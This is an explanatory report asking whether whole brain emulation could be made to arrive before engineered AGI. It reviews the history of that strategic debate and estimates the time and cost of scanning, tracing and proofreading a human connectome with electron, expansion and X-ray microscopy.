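# Could brain emulation be made to arrive before engineered artificial general intelligence?

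## What it would mean for brain emulation to come first

Whole brain emulation, also called mind uploading, is a proposed technology for copying the working of a brain into software. Scientists would scan a brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves as the brain would. Nobody has come close to doing this for a human, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards it. Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence would like to speed up the work so that brain emulation arrives before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as smart as humans in most or all kinds of thinking. Whether they could succeed depends largely on when each technology would otherwise arrive.

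### Neurons, maps and models

A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when enough signals add up. The spike runs along a fibre to junctions called synapses, where it usually releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a mouse about 70 million, an adult fruit fly about 140,000, and the worm *C. elegans* about 300. These counts come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the short public version of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025).

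A connectome is a map of every neuron in a brain and the synapses that join them, but it can't run as an emulation on its own. The electron microscopes used to make most connectomes show where the synapses are but reveal little about the molecules that set how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore count mapping structure as only one of three capabilities that an emulation needs.

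Emulating a brain involves recording its activity, mapping its wiring and building a model from both. Researchers record activity in a living brain, with electrodes or with fluorescent molecules that light up as neurons become active. They use the recordings to fit the model and later to test it. Mapping is done after death and destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick, image them, and use software to trace each neuron from section to section. Programmers then turn the wiring and recordings into equations, adjust the equations until the model's activity matches the real brain's, and connect the model to a simulated or robotic body. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete wiring maps of ever larger brains to become feasible, but they expect recordings of single cells in those brains to cover only a fraction of the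 neurons for the foreseeable future. Emulating a human brain will therefore require working out how most of its neurons behave from how they look.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the Oxford report from which the field took its definitions, uses "simulation" for a model that reproduces outward results and "emulation" for one that also reproduces their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far less information than its writer's brain. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

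A human emulation can be personal or generic. A personal emulation keeps one individual's memories and character, while a generic emulation models a typical human brain using data from many donors and doesn't reproduce any particular person. The alternative to both is engineered AGI (also called "de novo AGI"), which developers build by machine learning or some other design without copying a brain.

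### Why some people want emulation first

Supporters hope that developing emulation first would be safer because an emulated person would start out with human values such as compassion, whereas the designers of an engineered AGI would have to work out how to specify and instil them. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that psychology and psychiatry already offer ways to screen a human mind for antisocial tendencies. Nobody in this debate expects development to stop at emulations, since emulated researchers could go on to design AGI themselves, but supporters think they would do it more carefully. In the 2011 talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon gave the example of a project that leads its rivals by four years and can run emulated staff at a thousand times human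 speed. Its lead would become four thousand years of working time, some of which could go into safety.

### How the idea developed

The 2008 report grew out of a workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology asked what would have to happen before emulation became feasible. Sandberg and Bostrom set out to list the key technologies, the main uncertainties, and experiments that could reduce those uncertainties. They left ethics and personal identity for later and called the report a first draft.

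Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it as a whole. They would need a database of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes, and thought and behaviour would then emerge from the model as they do from the tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that engineers would need some understanding, if only to know which data matter. Emulation is feasible only if the brain has what they call scale separation, a level of detail below which the finer workings make no difference. A computer has such a level, so one can emulate an old games console by reproducing what its chips do to bits and ignoring the electrons. Whether a brain has one is an empirical question.

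Participants at the workshop considered eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be emulated. The coarsest represents the mind as high-level information processing, as classic AI programs do, and the finest follows quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, the group settled on levels four to six. Level four is a network of neurons that fire spikes, with synapses whose state can change. Level five adds electrical details, such as ion channels and the voltages and currents in different parts of each cell, and level six adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others suspected that early emulations might need elements from levels eight and nine, which track the states of protein complexes and where they sit in the cell. The choice of level has a large effect on timing, because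 finer models need much more computing power and coarser ones need more understanding of what the brain is doing. The group thought that a scan for levels four to six would have to resolve 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned in passing that another technology, such as artificial intelligence, might overtake emulation. People concerned with AI risk soon began to treat the order of arrival as a topic of its own. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer entry to AGI. Her 2011 talk then asked whether anyone could make emulation come first, which she said was the part she was least certain about. Emulation draws on computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. She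 thought that hardware progress was hard to influence and that computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, which extra research funding might ease. But progress on any of these inputs would also speed up brain-like AI, and she could not say whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more.

Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit considered whether humanity should accelerate emulation technology, and their best guess was that it should not. The forum thread *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* quotes the workshop's report, which was published by the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The participants put the chance of a good outcome at only roughly 14% if engineered AI came first. They still decided against accelerating emulation because they thought it would, if anything, bring machine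 superintelligence sooner, and that sooner was worse. According to the report, the way these opinions were gathered had many shortcomings. The reasoning also assumes that superintelligence was far enough away for work on emulation to bring it meaningfully closer, so it carries much less weight for someone who expects engineered AGI within a few years whatever neuroscientists do.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that even if the earliest possible emulation would be best, this is not necessarily a reason to favour progress towards emulation, because the research might produce neuromorphic AI instead. Neuromorphic AI borrows some features of the brain's organisation but does not reproduce its neurons faithfully enough to count as an emulation. Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for cases like this, where work on one technology leads to another. He also doubted that it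 would be better for emulation to come first. As Eth summarises the argument, engineered AGI will eventually be the more powerful kind, so a world that gets emulation first must survive a second dangerous transition that it might have avoided by getting engineered AGI first.

Eth's paper compares three routes to AGI: de novo, neuromorphic and emulation. He plots expected safety against similarity to the human brain and gets a J-shaped curve. On this curve, safety is middling for de novo AGI, falls for neuromorphic AI, which is messy inside and carries no guarantee of human values, and then climbs steeply for a faithful emulation, which has those values built in. A model of a generic brain sits between neuromorphic AI and emulation on his scale, so the arguments for uploading a known individual may not all apply to it. The curve illustrates his reasoning and is not based on measurements. He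 advises speeding up emulation only where doing so does not also make neuromorphic AI more likely to arrive first. He thought one technology met this condition, nanoscale probes that could observe synapses at work in a living brain.

The discussion stayed mostly theoretical for some years, then revived as many people moved their AGI forecasts closer and some wondered whether a concerted effort could make emulation arrive before AGI. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire on 22 and 23 May 2023 to consider the question. The organisers stated three conditions for the strategy: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed emulation up by a lot, and the speed-up must not bring other risks or ethical problems of its own. One speaker, David Dalrymple, built his plan around AI arriving in ten years,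 and another, Lisa Thiergart, said she had cut her own estimate for dangerous AI from ten years to five. The three winning project proposals received only $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. A second workshop drew sixty experts to Berkeley in May 2024, but afterwards Foresight Institute still reported no consensus on the best path to a human emulation and no firm idea of the funding or time each path would take.

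### Two dates and a gap

Brain emulation comes first if the date of the first useful human emulation (E) is earlier than the date of engineered AGI (A). If E is later, someone would have to close a gap of E − A.

There are two ways to close the gap. Money and AI tools could make emulation arrive earlier, for example by providing more microscopes or software that traces neurons with fewer mistakes. A pause, meaning an enforced halt or cap on the development of frontier AI, could delay engineered AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that emulation would arrive in 2060 and engineered AGI in 2035, a gap of 25 years. A large research programme that brought emulation forward to 2045 would cut the gap to ten years, and a pause of a little over ten years would then let emulation arrive first.

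Coupling changes this calculation. If the same neuroscience also brings engineered AGI forward by three years, to 2032, the gap is 13 years and the pause has to be longer. An effort can change the order of arrival only if it moves E and A by different amounts. AI tools raise a similar difficulty, since the general progress that improves them also brings A closer. A pause strict enough to hold back A might also deprive emulation researchers of tools they were counting on.

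Both arrival dates are uncertain, so emulation could come first without any special push, simply because AI turned out to be much harder than most people expect. Muehlhauser (2011), in *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, suggested that emulation should be easier to predict than AI because it relies mostly on scaling up existing technologies such as microscopy and large simulations. That is plausible for the scanning. It is less convincing for the neuroscience, which Salamon identified as the likely bottleneck and where nobody can yet say how much biological detail is enough.

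### What should count as first

The date E depends heavily on which degree of success is required, and Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish several. A "functional" emulation produces basic activity of the right kind, such as the slow waves of deep sleep or the patterns of wakefulness. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do. An "individual" emulation also keeps most of one person's memories and skills. A "social role-fit" emulation can fill a particular role, for example by doing all the tasks of an ordinary human job.

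Years of work could separate the lowest of these from the highest. In their public summary, Zanichelli and colleagues list what a "minimal brain emulation" must have: nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, diverse cell types, neurons modelled at least as simple spiking points, and a time step short enough to follow the spikes. None of these concerns learning, which the full report treats as a separate scale running from seconds through days to years. A human-sized model with frozen synapses could therefore qualify as a minimal emulation and still be unable to remember in the afternoon what it heard in the morning. It would be a scientific landmark, but it could not do a year of AI safety research or hold any other job, so its arrival would give advocates of emulation-first almost none of what they want.

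"First" should therefore mean a useful emulation, one that learns over weeks and months and can do skilled work. It need not be a copy of a particular person. But a generic brain that can learn but may have no skills might need something like an education before it could work, and that would take time unless the emulation ran faster than a biological brain. The definition should also include speed and price, because both affect how useful an emulation is. Salamon's four thousand years depend on emulations that run a thousand times faster than people, whereas one that needed a month of computing for each hour of thought would add little to research. At the 2023 workshop, the researcher Jacob Cannell set a stricter test, at least for emulation as a source of labour, which was that its total cost must be no higher than that of AGI.

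## Scanning a human brain: microscopes, years and cost

The scan is the easiest part of a human emulation to price, because most of its cost follows from the number of scope-years it takes, where one scope-year is the work of one microscope running for one year. That number is the volume of the brain divided by the volume one microscope can image in a year. A human brain fills about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, roughly 2,400 times as much as a mouse brain. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to trace all its wiring is about one cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

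The scan time depends on the resolution required, which microscopists describe by the size of a voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, assume that tracing works with voxels under 18 nanometres on every side, or under 13 nanometres across and 46 deep. They call this a best case, since a microscope can record small voxels and still produce a blurred picture, and a badly stained sample may be untraceable at any voxel size. Halving the side of a voxel means recording eight times as many voxels, so a small difference in the assumed resolution makes a large difference to the estimated cost.

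### Preparing the tissue

To prepare a brain for scanning, technicians first fix it by pumping chemicals through its blood vessels. These chemicals bind the proteins in each cell together, so the tissue keeps its structure after death. The next step depends on whether they will image the brain with electrons or with light.

For electron microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in heavy metals, which make the cell membranes visible, and set it in resin. A diamond knife then shaves off sections 30 to 40 nanometres thick, and a machine collects them on a moving tape. One such machine can collect over 4,000 a day. A human brain would yield about 3.3 billion sections 3 millimetres square and 40 nanometres thick, and Collins and colleagues calculate that 200 cutting machines would need 11.4 years to cut them. Sections also fold, warp and tear, and a lost section leaves a gap in every neuron that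 ran through it. One proposed remedy is to cut slices up to 10,000 nanometres thick, image the surface, and shave it down with a beam of ions between images.

Expansion microscopy avoids most of the cutting by making the tissue bigger. The most complete version so far is LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics), which Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues developed on mouse brains in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025). They add acrylamide, a gel ingredient, to the fixative so that molecules in the cells can later bond to a gel. After slicing the brain, they add compounds that give more proteins an anchor point, then form a gel throughout the tissue. Heat and chemicals loosen the tissue's own structure, and the gel swells about fourfold in water, carrying the anchored proteins with it.

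At this stage they can add antibodies that mark particular proteins. They then form a second gel, which doesn't swell but stops the first from shrinking, and a third, which swells and brings the total expansion to about sixteenfold in each direction. Between steps they neutralise leftover reactive groups so that the gels don't bond to one another. Finally, they add a fluorescent dye that sticks to nearly all proteins and makes the whole structure visible.

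### Electron microscopes: about 190,000 scope-years

A cubic millimetre contains 10<sup>15</sup> voxels measuring 10 nanometres on each side, so a 500 cubic millimetre mouse brain contains 5 × 10<sup>17</sup>. A microscope that records 200 million voxels a second would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 80 years, to scan the whole brain. Twenty microscopes could do it in four years. Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain this way, though it is sometimes described as already done, and the 80-year figure is extrapolated from much smaller samples. The same calculation for a human brain gives 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> voxels and about 190,000 years for one microscope.

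The assumed rate of 200 million voxels a second is about three times the rate achieved on the one cubic millimetre human sample. That scan took 326 days on a microscope that had 61 electron beams and cost about $4 million. It averaged about 67 million voxels a second, each measuring 4 by 4 by 33 nanometres. Collins and colleagues estimate that one such machine would need 1.05 million years to scan a human brain. They estimate 333,333 years for a newer type, which costs about $500,000 and steers its beam across nine neighbouring patches before the stage has to move. That works out at close to 200 million voxels a second, which assumes the microscope never stops. The group that built four of these machines expected them to run 65% of the time and to image one cubic millimetre in 37 days between them. At that pace, one machine would need about 490,000 years to scan a human brain.

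Electron microscopes resolve more detail than tracing neurons requires, and they have long been used in connectomics. But they reveal little about chemistry, because different receptor proteins look the same and antibodies can pick out only one or two kinds of protein in each section. If the model needs many molecular measurements at each synapse, even a complete set of electron micrographs will not supply them.

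### Expansion microscopes: 900,000 scope-years, or 16,000

Tavakoli and colleagues imaged their expanded tissue with a spinning-disk confocal microscope, a standard laboratory instrument that scans with around 300 points of light at once. It resolves about 280 nanometres across and 730 in depth. Because the tissue had been expanded sixteenfold in each direction, that corresponds to roughly 20 and 50 nanometres in the original tissue, close to the resolution of electron microscopes. To test whether people could follow neurons through these images, two tracers followed 37 stretches of axon, the thin output fibre of a neuron, without seeing a separate label that marked the true path, and took a wrong turn in only one.

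LICONN can also show where labelled proteins are, in the same tissue and at the same resolution as the structure. Published examples include proteins on both the sending and receiving sides of a synapse. A microscope can separate perhaps four to six labels in one pass. Washing the labels out and staining again might raise the total to about twenty, but each round requires another pass, so four rounds roughly quadruple the scope-years.

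Imaging a sample of 0.00095 cubic millimetres took 6.5 hours, at an average of 17 million voxels a second. A microscope that repeated this around the clock would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take roughly 900,000 scope-years, nearly five times the figure for electron microscopes.

The researchers chose that microscope because it was widely available, but faster ones exist. *Expansion-assisted selective plane illumination microscopy for nanoscale imaging of centimeter-scale tissues* (Glaser, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2025) describes one called ExA-SPIM, which lights up a thin sheet of tissue and photographs it through a lens made for inspecting electronics. Its 151-megapixel camera records up to 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times as fast as LICONN. At that speed, scanning a human brain would take about 16,000 scope-years instead of 900,000. Optimistic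 estimates of the cost of scanning start from the lower number.

But the lens that makes ExA-SPIM fast also limits its resolution. It can resolve details 1,500 nanometres across, which corresponds to about 94 nanometres in the original tissue after sixteenfold expansion, compared with 20 for LICONN. Matching LICONN would require expanding the tissue about 75 times in each direction. The gel would then have more than 400,000 times the volume of the original tissue, and the dye would be correspondingly diluted. Collins and colleagues considered using the microscope with 24-fold expansion and concluded that its voxels, about 42 by 42 by 104 nanometres, would probably still be too large for tracing. The figure of 16,000 scope-years is therefore for a microscope with ExA-SPIM's speed and much sharper optics, which nobody has built.

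Some evidence suggests that such a machine is possible. Another group put expanded tissue in a gel that breaks down under ultraviolet light. Their microscope images the top layer, dissolves it, and moves on to the next, so a sharp lens with a short reach can image a thick sample. They imaged a mouse olfactory bulb, expanded twofold, in ten days, which works out to about 700 million voxels a second. The images were good enough to reconstruct axons but missed some dendrites (a neuron's input branches) and synapses.

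Collins and colleagues estimate that the same microscope would need 11,363 years to scan a human brain expanded 4.5-fold. That is probably too low, because ordinary light microscopes resolve 200 to 300 nanometres at best, so 4.5-fold expansion gives an effective resolution of 44 to 67 nanometres however small the voxels are. At LICONN's voxel size, a human brain contains about 4.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> voxels, and recording them at 700 million a second would take about 22,000 scope-years. That is close enough to 16,000 to make tens of thousands of scope-years a reasonable engineering target. Some light-sheet microscopes are much slower, and two other designs in the same comparison would need 373,000 and 545,000 years with 24-fold expansion.

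| Method | Voxels in the original tissue (nm) | Scope-years per human brain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61-beam electron microscope | 4 × 4 × 33 | 1,050,000 | Measured on about 1 mm³ |
| LICONN as published | 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 | 900,000 | Measured on 0.00095 mm³ |
| Beam-steering electron microscope | 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 | 333,000 | Projected, with no downtime |
| Electron microscope at 200 million voxels a second | 10 × 10 × 10 | 190,000 | Calculated |
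| LICONN tissue at ExA-SPIM speed | 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 | 16,000 | Requires a new microscope |
| ExA-SPIM with 24-fold expansion | 42 × 42 × 104 | 900 | Probably too coarse to trace |

### X-rays and the one-year claim

A synchrotron is a ring, often hundreds of metres around, in which electrons moving at nearly the speed of light give off very bright X-rays. These X-rays pass through thick tissue, so a synchrotron can image a block of tissue that hasn't been cut into thin slices. Logan Collins has reportedly suggested that a synchrotron could image a human brain in about a year, which would be a large improvement on every figure above.

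A coarse scan of a human brain could realistically be done in a year. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of roughly ten synchrotron facilities, mostly in Asia and the Pacific, plans to map a human brain at 0.3 micrometres in slabs 2 to 3 millimetres thick. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it has reached one cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, a human brain would take 2.3 years of beam time, so several facilities sharing the work could finish within a year. That resolution is enough to show where cells are and where the long fibres run, but it is far too coarse to show individual synapses, and SYNAPSE has no plans to scan at a finer one.

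Collins has proposed combining the X-rays with expansion. Expanding tissue about seventeenfold would bring 0.3 micrometre voxels down to 18 nanometres, but the tissue's volume would grow about 4,900 times. At one cubic millimetre a minute, scanning a human brain would then take about 11,000 years of beam time. SYNAPSE hopes to reach 0.2 cubic millimetres a second, twelve times its present speed, which would cut this to about 930 years. Finishing in one year would mean running more than 900 beamlines (the experimental stations around a synchrotron) at a speed that SYNAPSE has yet to reach. For the one-year claim to hold, either scanning must become several hundred times faster still, or there must be some way to trace neurons in much coarser images.

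Experiments combining tissue expansion with X-ray imaging have only begun. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) shows cell bodies in brain tissue expanded about eightfold. The voxel size was 2.95 micrometres, or about 370 nanometres in the original tissue. Cell bodies are about 10 micrometres across, hundreds of times wider than the gap the method would eventually have to resolve. Such samples will also have to be kept very cold during synchrotron imaging.

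Other X-ray techniques already come close to the necessary resolution without expanding the tissue. Bosch, Aidukas and colleagues resolved features smaller than 40 nanometres in fixed brain tissue (*Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure*, 2025). But their samples were only tens of micrometres across. A human brain contains nearly ten billion cubes with sides of 50 micrometres, and scanning them all at present speeds would take millions of years.

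*Experimental comparison of X-ray ptychographic and holographic nanotomography of metal-stained neuronal tissue* (Pacureanu, Thies and colleagues, 2025) compares two high-resolution X-ray techniques on the same frozen sample at two synchrotrons. A larger project would need this kind of groundwork. The heavy-metal stain shows structure, as it does in electron microscopy, so X-ray images of this kind would miss most of the molecular information.

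### Machines, staff and dollars

The number of microscopes a project needs depends on its deadline. A project that requires 16,000 scope-years can finish in one year with 16,000 microscopes or in five years with 3,200. The longer schedule is much cheaper because a microscope lasts several years, and a one-year project leaves most of that life unused unless it has more brains to scan.

Published estimates for the fast expansion scan range from $1 billion to $4 billion, mostly because of differences in microscope price. 16,000 microscopes would cost $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion at $50,000 to $100,000 each, a price that covers only parts and assumes mass production. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, about the price of an ExA-SPIM system today, they would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion. The five-year schedule would lower the cost at today's price to between $560 million and $800 million. All of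 these figures exclude the cost of developing the sharper optics, and a sharper lens with the same field of view could well cost more than ExA-SPIM's.

Electron microscopy would cost far more. It would take 190,000 scope-years, so finishing in five years would require 38,000 machines. At $500,000 to $4 million each, they would cost $19 billion to $152 billion, and maintenance over the five years could cost about as much again. LICONN with its present microscope would need 180,000 machines to finish in five years, which would cost $54 billion if each machine cost $300,000.

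Staffing depends on how finely technicians have to cut the brain. If they divide it into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre and spend 1.5 to 2.5 hours on each, loading gels, changing solutions and mounting samples, the work would take 1.8 million to 3 million hours. That would occupy 900 to 1,500 people for a year, or perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 including supervisors and quality control. At $150,000 a person including overheads, staff would cost $150 million to $300 million, a small part of the budget. Factories would also have to make 16,000 microscopes, but they now produce only a few hundred comparable ones a year.

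Blocks of that size might be too thick. Expanded sixteenfold, a one millimetre block is 16 millimetres deep, and Glaser and colleagues note that standard high-resolution lenses focus less than one millimetre into a sample. LICONN's largest published sample was only 22 micrometres thick before expansion. If the brain had to be cut into layers 50 micrometres thick to suit an ordinary lens, there would be twenty times as many pieces to handle, and the work might take 18,000 to 30,000 people. Dissolving each layer of a block after imaging it would avoid the extra cutting. Otherwise, technicians would need a clean way to cut the soft, swollen gel, or to cut the tissue beforehand without preventing it from swelling. Collins and colleagues found no reliable method for either.

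Storage is another large cost. At 18 nanometres and one byte per voxel, the raw images of a human brain would fill about 206 exabytes (206 million terabytes), and the hard disks to hold them would cost about $2.3 billion at 2023 prices. At 10 nanometres, the images would fill 1.2 zettabytes and the disks would cost about $13 billion, several times the price of the microscopes. Compression could remove most of this expense. One recent method shrinks electron microscope images by a factor of up to 128 with little harm to the tracing, which would reduce the $13 billion to about $100 million. The project would have to compress the images as it produced them, because a one-year scan at 10 nanometres generates about 38 terabytes every second. Tracing the neurons and correcting the software's mistakes add further costs, and at present they are a worse bottleneck than the imaging.

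Of these assumptions, the speed at which a microscope can record traceable images affects the total most. Increasing it from 17 million to 946 million voxels a second cuts the work by a factor of 56. Relaxing the voxel size from 10 to 18 nanometres on each side cuts the work by a factor of about six, and moving from today's price for a light-sheet microscope to the lowest mass-production estimate cuts the cost by a factor of about five. A funder who wanted an affordable human scan would therefore gain more by funding a few years of work on optics and expansion chemistry than by buying thousands of today's microscopes.

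### What more machines cannot shorten

With twelve times as many microscopes, a one-year scan could in principle take a month. The fast expansion method would then need about 200,000 microscopes, and some steps would still take as long as before.

Chemical preparation is the first limit on scanning speed. Forming a gel takes around 12 hours, softening the tissue about four, and swelling it about two. Later gels and each round of antibodies add more time, so a millimetre block takes four or five days to prepare even with no delays between steps. Thicker blocks take much longer because chemicals spread through tissue by diffusion, and diffusion time grows with the square of the distance. Once technicians have fixed, cut and stained a whole human brain, getting the last images would realistically take at least several weeks.

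Imaging each block under a microscope also takes time. One cubic millimetre takes 285 days at LICONN's published speed and five days at ExA-SPIM's speed. More microscopes can image more blocks at once, but they don't shorten the time for any single block unless technicians cut it into smaller pieces, and every extra cut adds a place where software has to rejoin broken fibres.

Rehearsals would probably take longer than either. The scan destroys the brain, so a team that later discovers it should have stained for another protein can't go back. It could start again with another donor for a generic emulation, but not for an emulation of a particular person. Any careful project would therefore first scan at least one whole mouse brain, build a model from it, and check that the model behaves like a mouse. At the fast expansion rate, imaging a mouse brain takes only about seven scope-years, so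 80 microscopes could finish in about a month. Building and testing the model takes longer, and if the model fails, the team has to change the chemistry and scan another mouse.

Even with plenty of machines and software that traces neurons without human help, each successful rehearsal on a mouse brain would plausibly take at least two to four months, and the human scan would take about as long. If a project needed three or four attempts on mice, it would take a year or more before it could safely begin on a human brain.

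## Tracing the wiring: how the cost per neuron has fallen

A scan produces a huge stack of pictures. Working out which grey shapes belong to which neuron takes three steps: alignment, segmentation and proofreading. Computers do nearly all of the alignment and segmentation, but people do most of the proofreading, so it accounts for most of the estimated cost of a mammalian connectome.

### From images to a wiring diagram

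Alignment corrects for warped or folded sections and matches up neighbouring images, so that a fibre leaving one section appears in the same place on the next. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recent methods have in some cases left only 0.06% of image pairs misaligned. Even that rate is a problem for long fibres, because an axon that runs one millimetre straight through 20-nanometre sections crosses 50,000 images and would pass through about 30 misalignments.

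Segmentation divides the aligned images into separate cells. Neural networks trained on hand-labelled examples predict which voxels belong to the same cell. One common type, the flood-filling network, starts at a single voxel and spreads outwards until it reaches the cell's edge. The software produces many fragments, then joins those that seem to belong to the same neuron. Other networks find the synapses, and the connectome is the resulting list of which neuron connects to which. Tracing by hand took an average of 11.2 hours per neuron in early dense reconstructions.

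The software makes two kinds of mistake. *ConnectomeBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can do proofreading, defines a split error as breaking one neuron into separate pieces and a merge error as joining pieces of different neurons. A split near the tip of a branch loses only a few synapses, but one near the cell body can lose most of the axon, and a merge can assign one neuron thousands of connections that belong to another.

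*Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs* reports a measured error rate for a piece of mouse hippocampus about one millimetre square and a tenth of a millimetre thick. The software traced the longer axons of pyramidal cells, a widely branching type of neuron, for an average of 108 micrometres between errors. At that rate, an axon with ten millimetres of branches would contain more than 90 errors. The sample was also missing 39 of its 2,048 sections, including five in a row.

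Proofreaders search each neuron in a three-dimensional viewer for loose ends and implausible shapes, check them against the original images, and join or cut the pieces. Tavakoli and colleagues still needed this step for their expanded tissue. They wrote a script that took an expert straight to the likely end of each axon fragment, and they inspected 2,674 fragments for splits and 18,667 axons for shapes that suggested a merge. Larger projects often correct the most important errors first. For *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026), which covers a fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, proofreaders worked through the unattached fragments with more than 100 outgoing connections, starting with the largest.

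### Worms, flies and the price of a neuron

The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986 after a decade of manual work. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) compares it with a later project that completed eight worm connectomes in two years, forty times as fast. The 1986 connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, or roughly $5 million for 300 neurons.

The cost has since fallen to about $100 per neuron for small animals. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) gives fruit flies as the example, and the longer report Schons wrote with Zanichelli and others applies the same figure to larval zebrafish. For rodents, Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron. These figures don't form a clean trend because they cover different animals and different parts of the work. Zanichelli and colleagues think a precise historical trendline isn't yet possible,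 partly because published methods differ in image quality and computing power.

The labour figures are easier to compare. According to *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, from the British government's research funding agency, UKRI, proofreading the first map of a whole adult fly brain took an estimated 33 person-years of work by researchers in more than 76 laboratories and volunteers from the public. That is just under half an hour for each of the brain's roughly 140,000 neurons, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

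The newest large connectome took about the same effort per neuron. In September 2026, Google Research announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord in *A connectomics milestone*, calling it the largest brain map to date. It made the map with the Janelia research campus and other partners. The map contains 166,700 neurons, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, the scientific paper on the map, reports that 29 expert proofreaders spent an estimated 44 person-years on it over three years, or a little over half an hour per neuron.

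Correcting the local axon of one pyramidal cell in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours, some 80 times as long as correcting a fly neuron. That comes to $400 at $10 an hour for outsourced labour, and a laboratory that hires a reconstruction service might pay $500 to $1,000. But pyramidal cells are among the hardest neurons to trace. *Eyewire II* reports median editing times of two to 41 minutes for cells in a mouse retina, depending on the cell type, and 111 people proofread more than 25,000 of them in a year. The average time per neuron for a whole brain therefore depends heavily on the mix of cells and on how far their axons run.

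A billion-dollar budget would allow about $10 per neuron for a mouse and only $0.01 for a human, who has about 1,200 times as many neurons. The cost would have to fall from $1,000 per neuron by a factor of 100 for a mouse and 100,000 for a human. The human target depends on how much a funder would spend. Zanichelli and colleagues use $100 billion as the human threshold in their public summary. That would allow a little over $1 per neuron, a price their cost chart projects by about 2030.

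### What a mouse connectome looked like in 2023

The largest piece of mouse brain reconstructed in this detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about one five-hundredth of the whole brain. The MICrONS Consortium (2025) released the reconstruction in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, with 1,046,656 corrections made by September 2024. *ConnectomeBench* says the sample contains about 200,000 proofread neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues count only about 1,700 as fully proofread, or 2% of its neurons. In a human sample of similar size, proofreaders have finished about 100 of 16,000 neurons.

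In 2023, the medical research charity Wellcome published a report on what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. As Schons summarises it, 20 electron microscopes would run for about five years and produce 500 petabytes of images at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the project could take up to 17 years. A version of the estimate by E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops brain-mapping methods, adds $800 million for alignment and segmentation. On those figures, proofreading makes up 86% to 95% of the total cost.

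Published accounts of the estimate disagree about how much labour is needed. Wellcome's web page gives about 100,000 person-years of proofreading, whereas *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault et al., 2024) gives 300,000 to 1 million, citing the report. The larger range fits the price better if proofreaders earning about $10 an hour do most of the work, since $7 billion would then pay for 350,000 person-years. The paper also scales the total cost up by brain volume, which gives $20 trillion to $59 trillion for a human connectome.

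### Software that judges the shape of a neuron

PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google Research and its collaborators, could greatly reduce this labour. It first segments the images into fragments, then proposes many ways of assembling them into neurons. A separate network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, scores how plausible each assembled shape is as a neuron. It looks at a larger region than the network that made the fragments. Human proofreaders make a similar judgement when they notice that an axon turns back on itself or a cell appears to have two bodies.

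In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues (2025) tested PATHFINDER on all the axons in a volume of mouse cortex. It made about a tenth as many errors in reconstructing axons as the previous best method. They calculate that this would let proofreaders work up to 84 times as fast as earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain had assumed.

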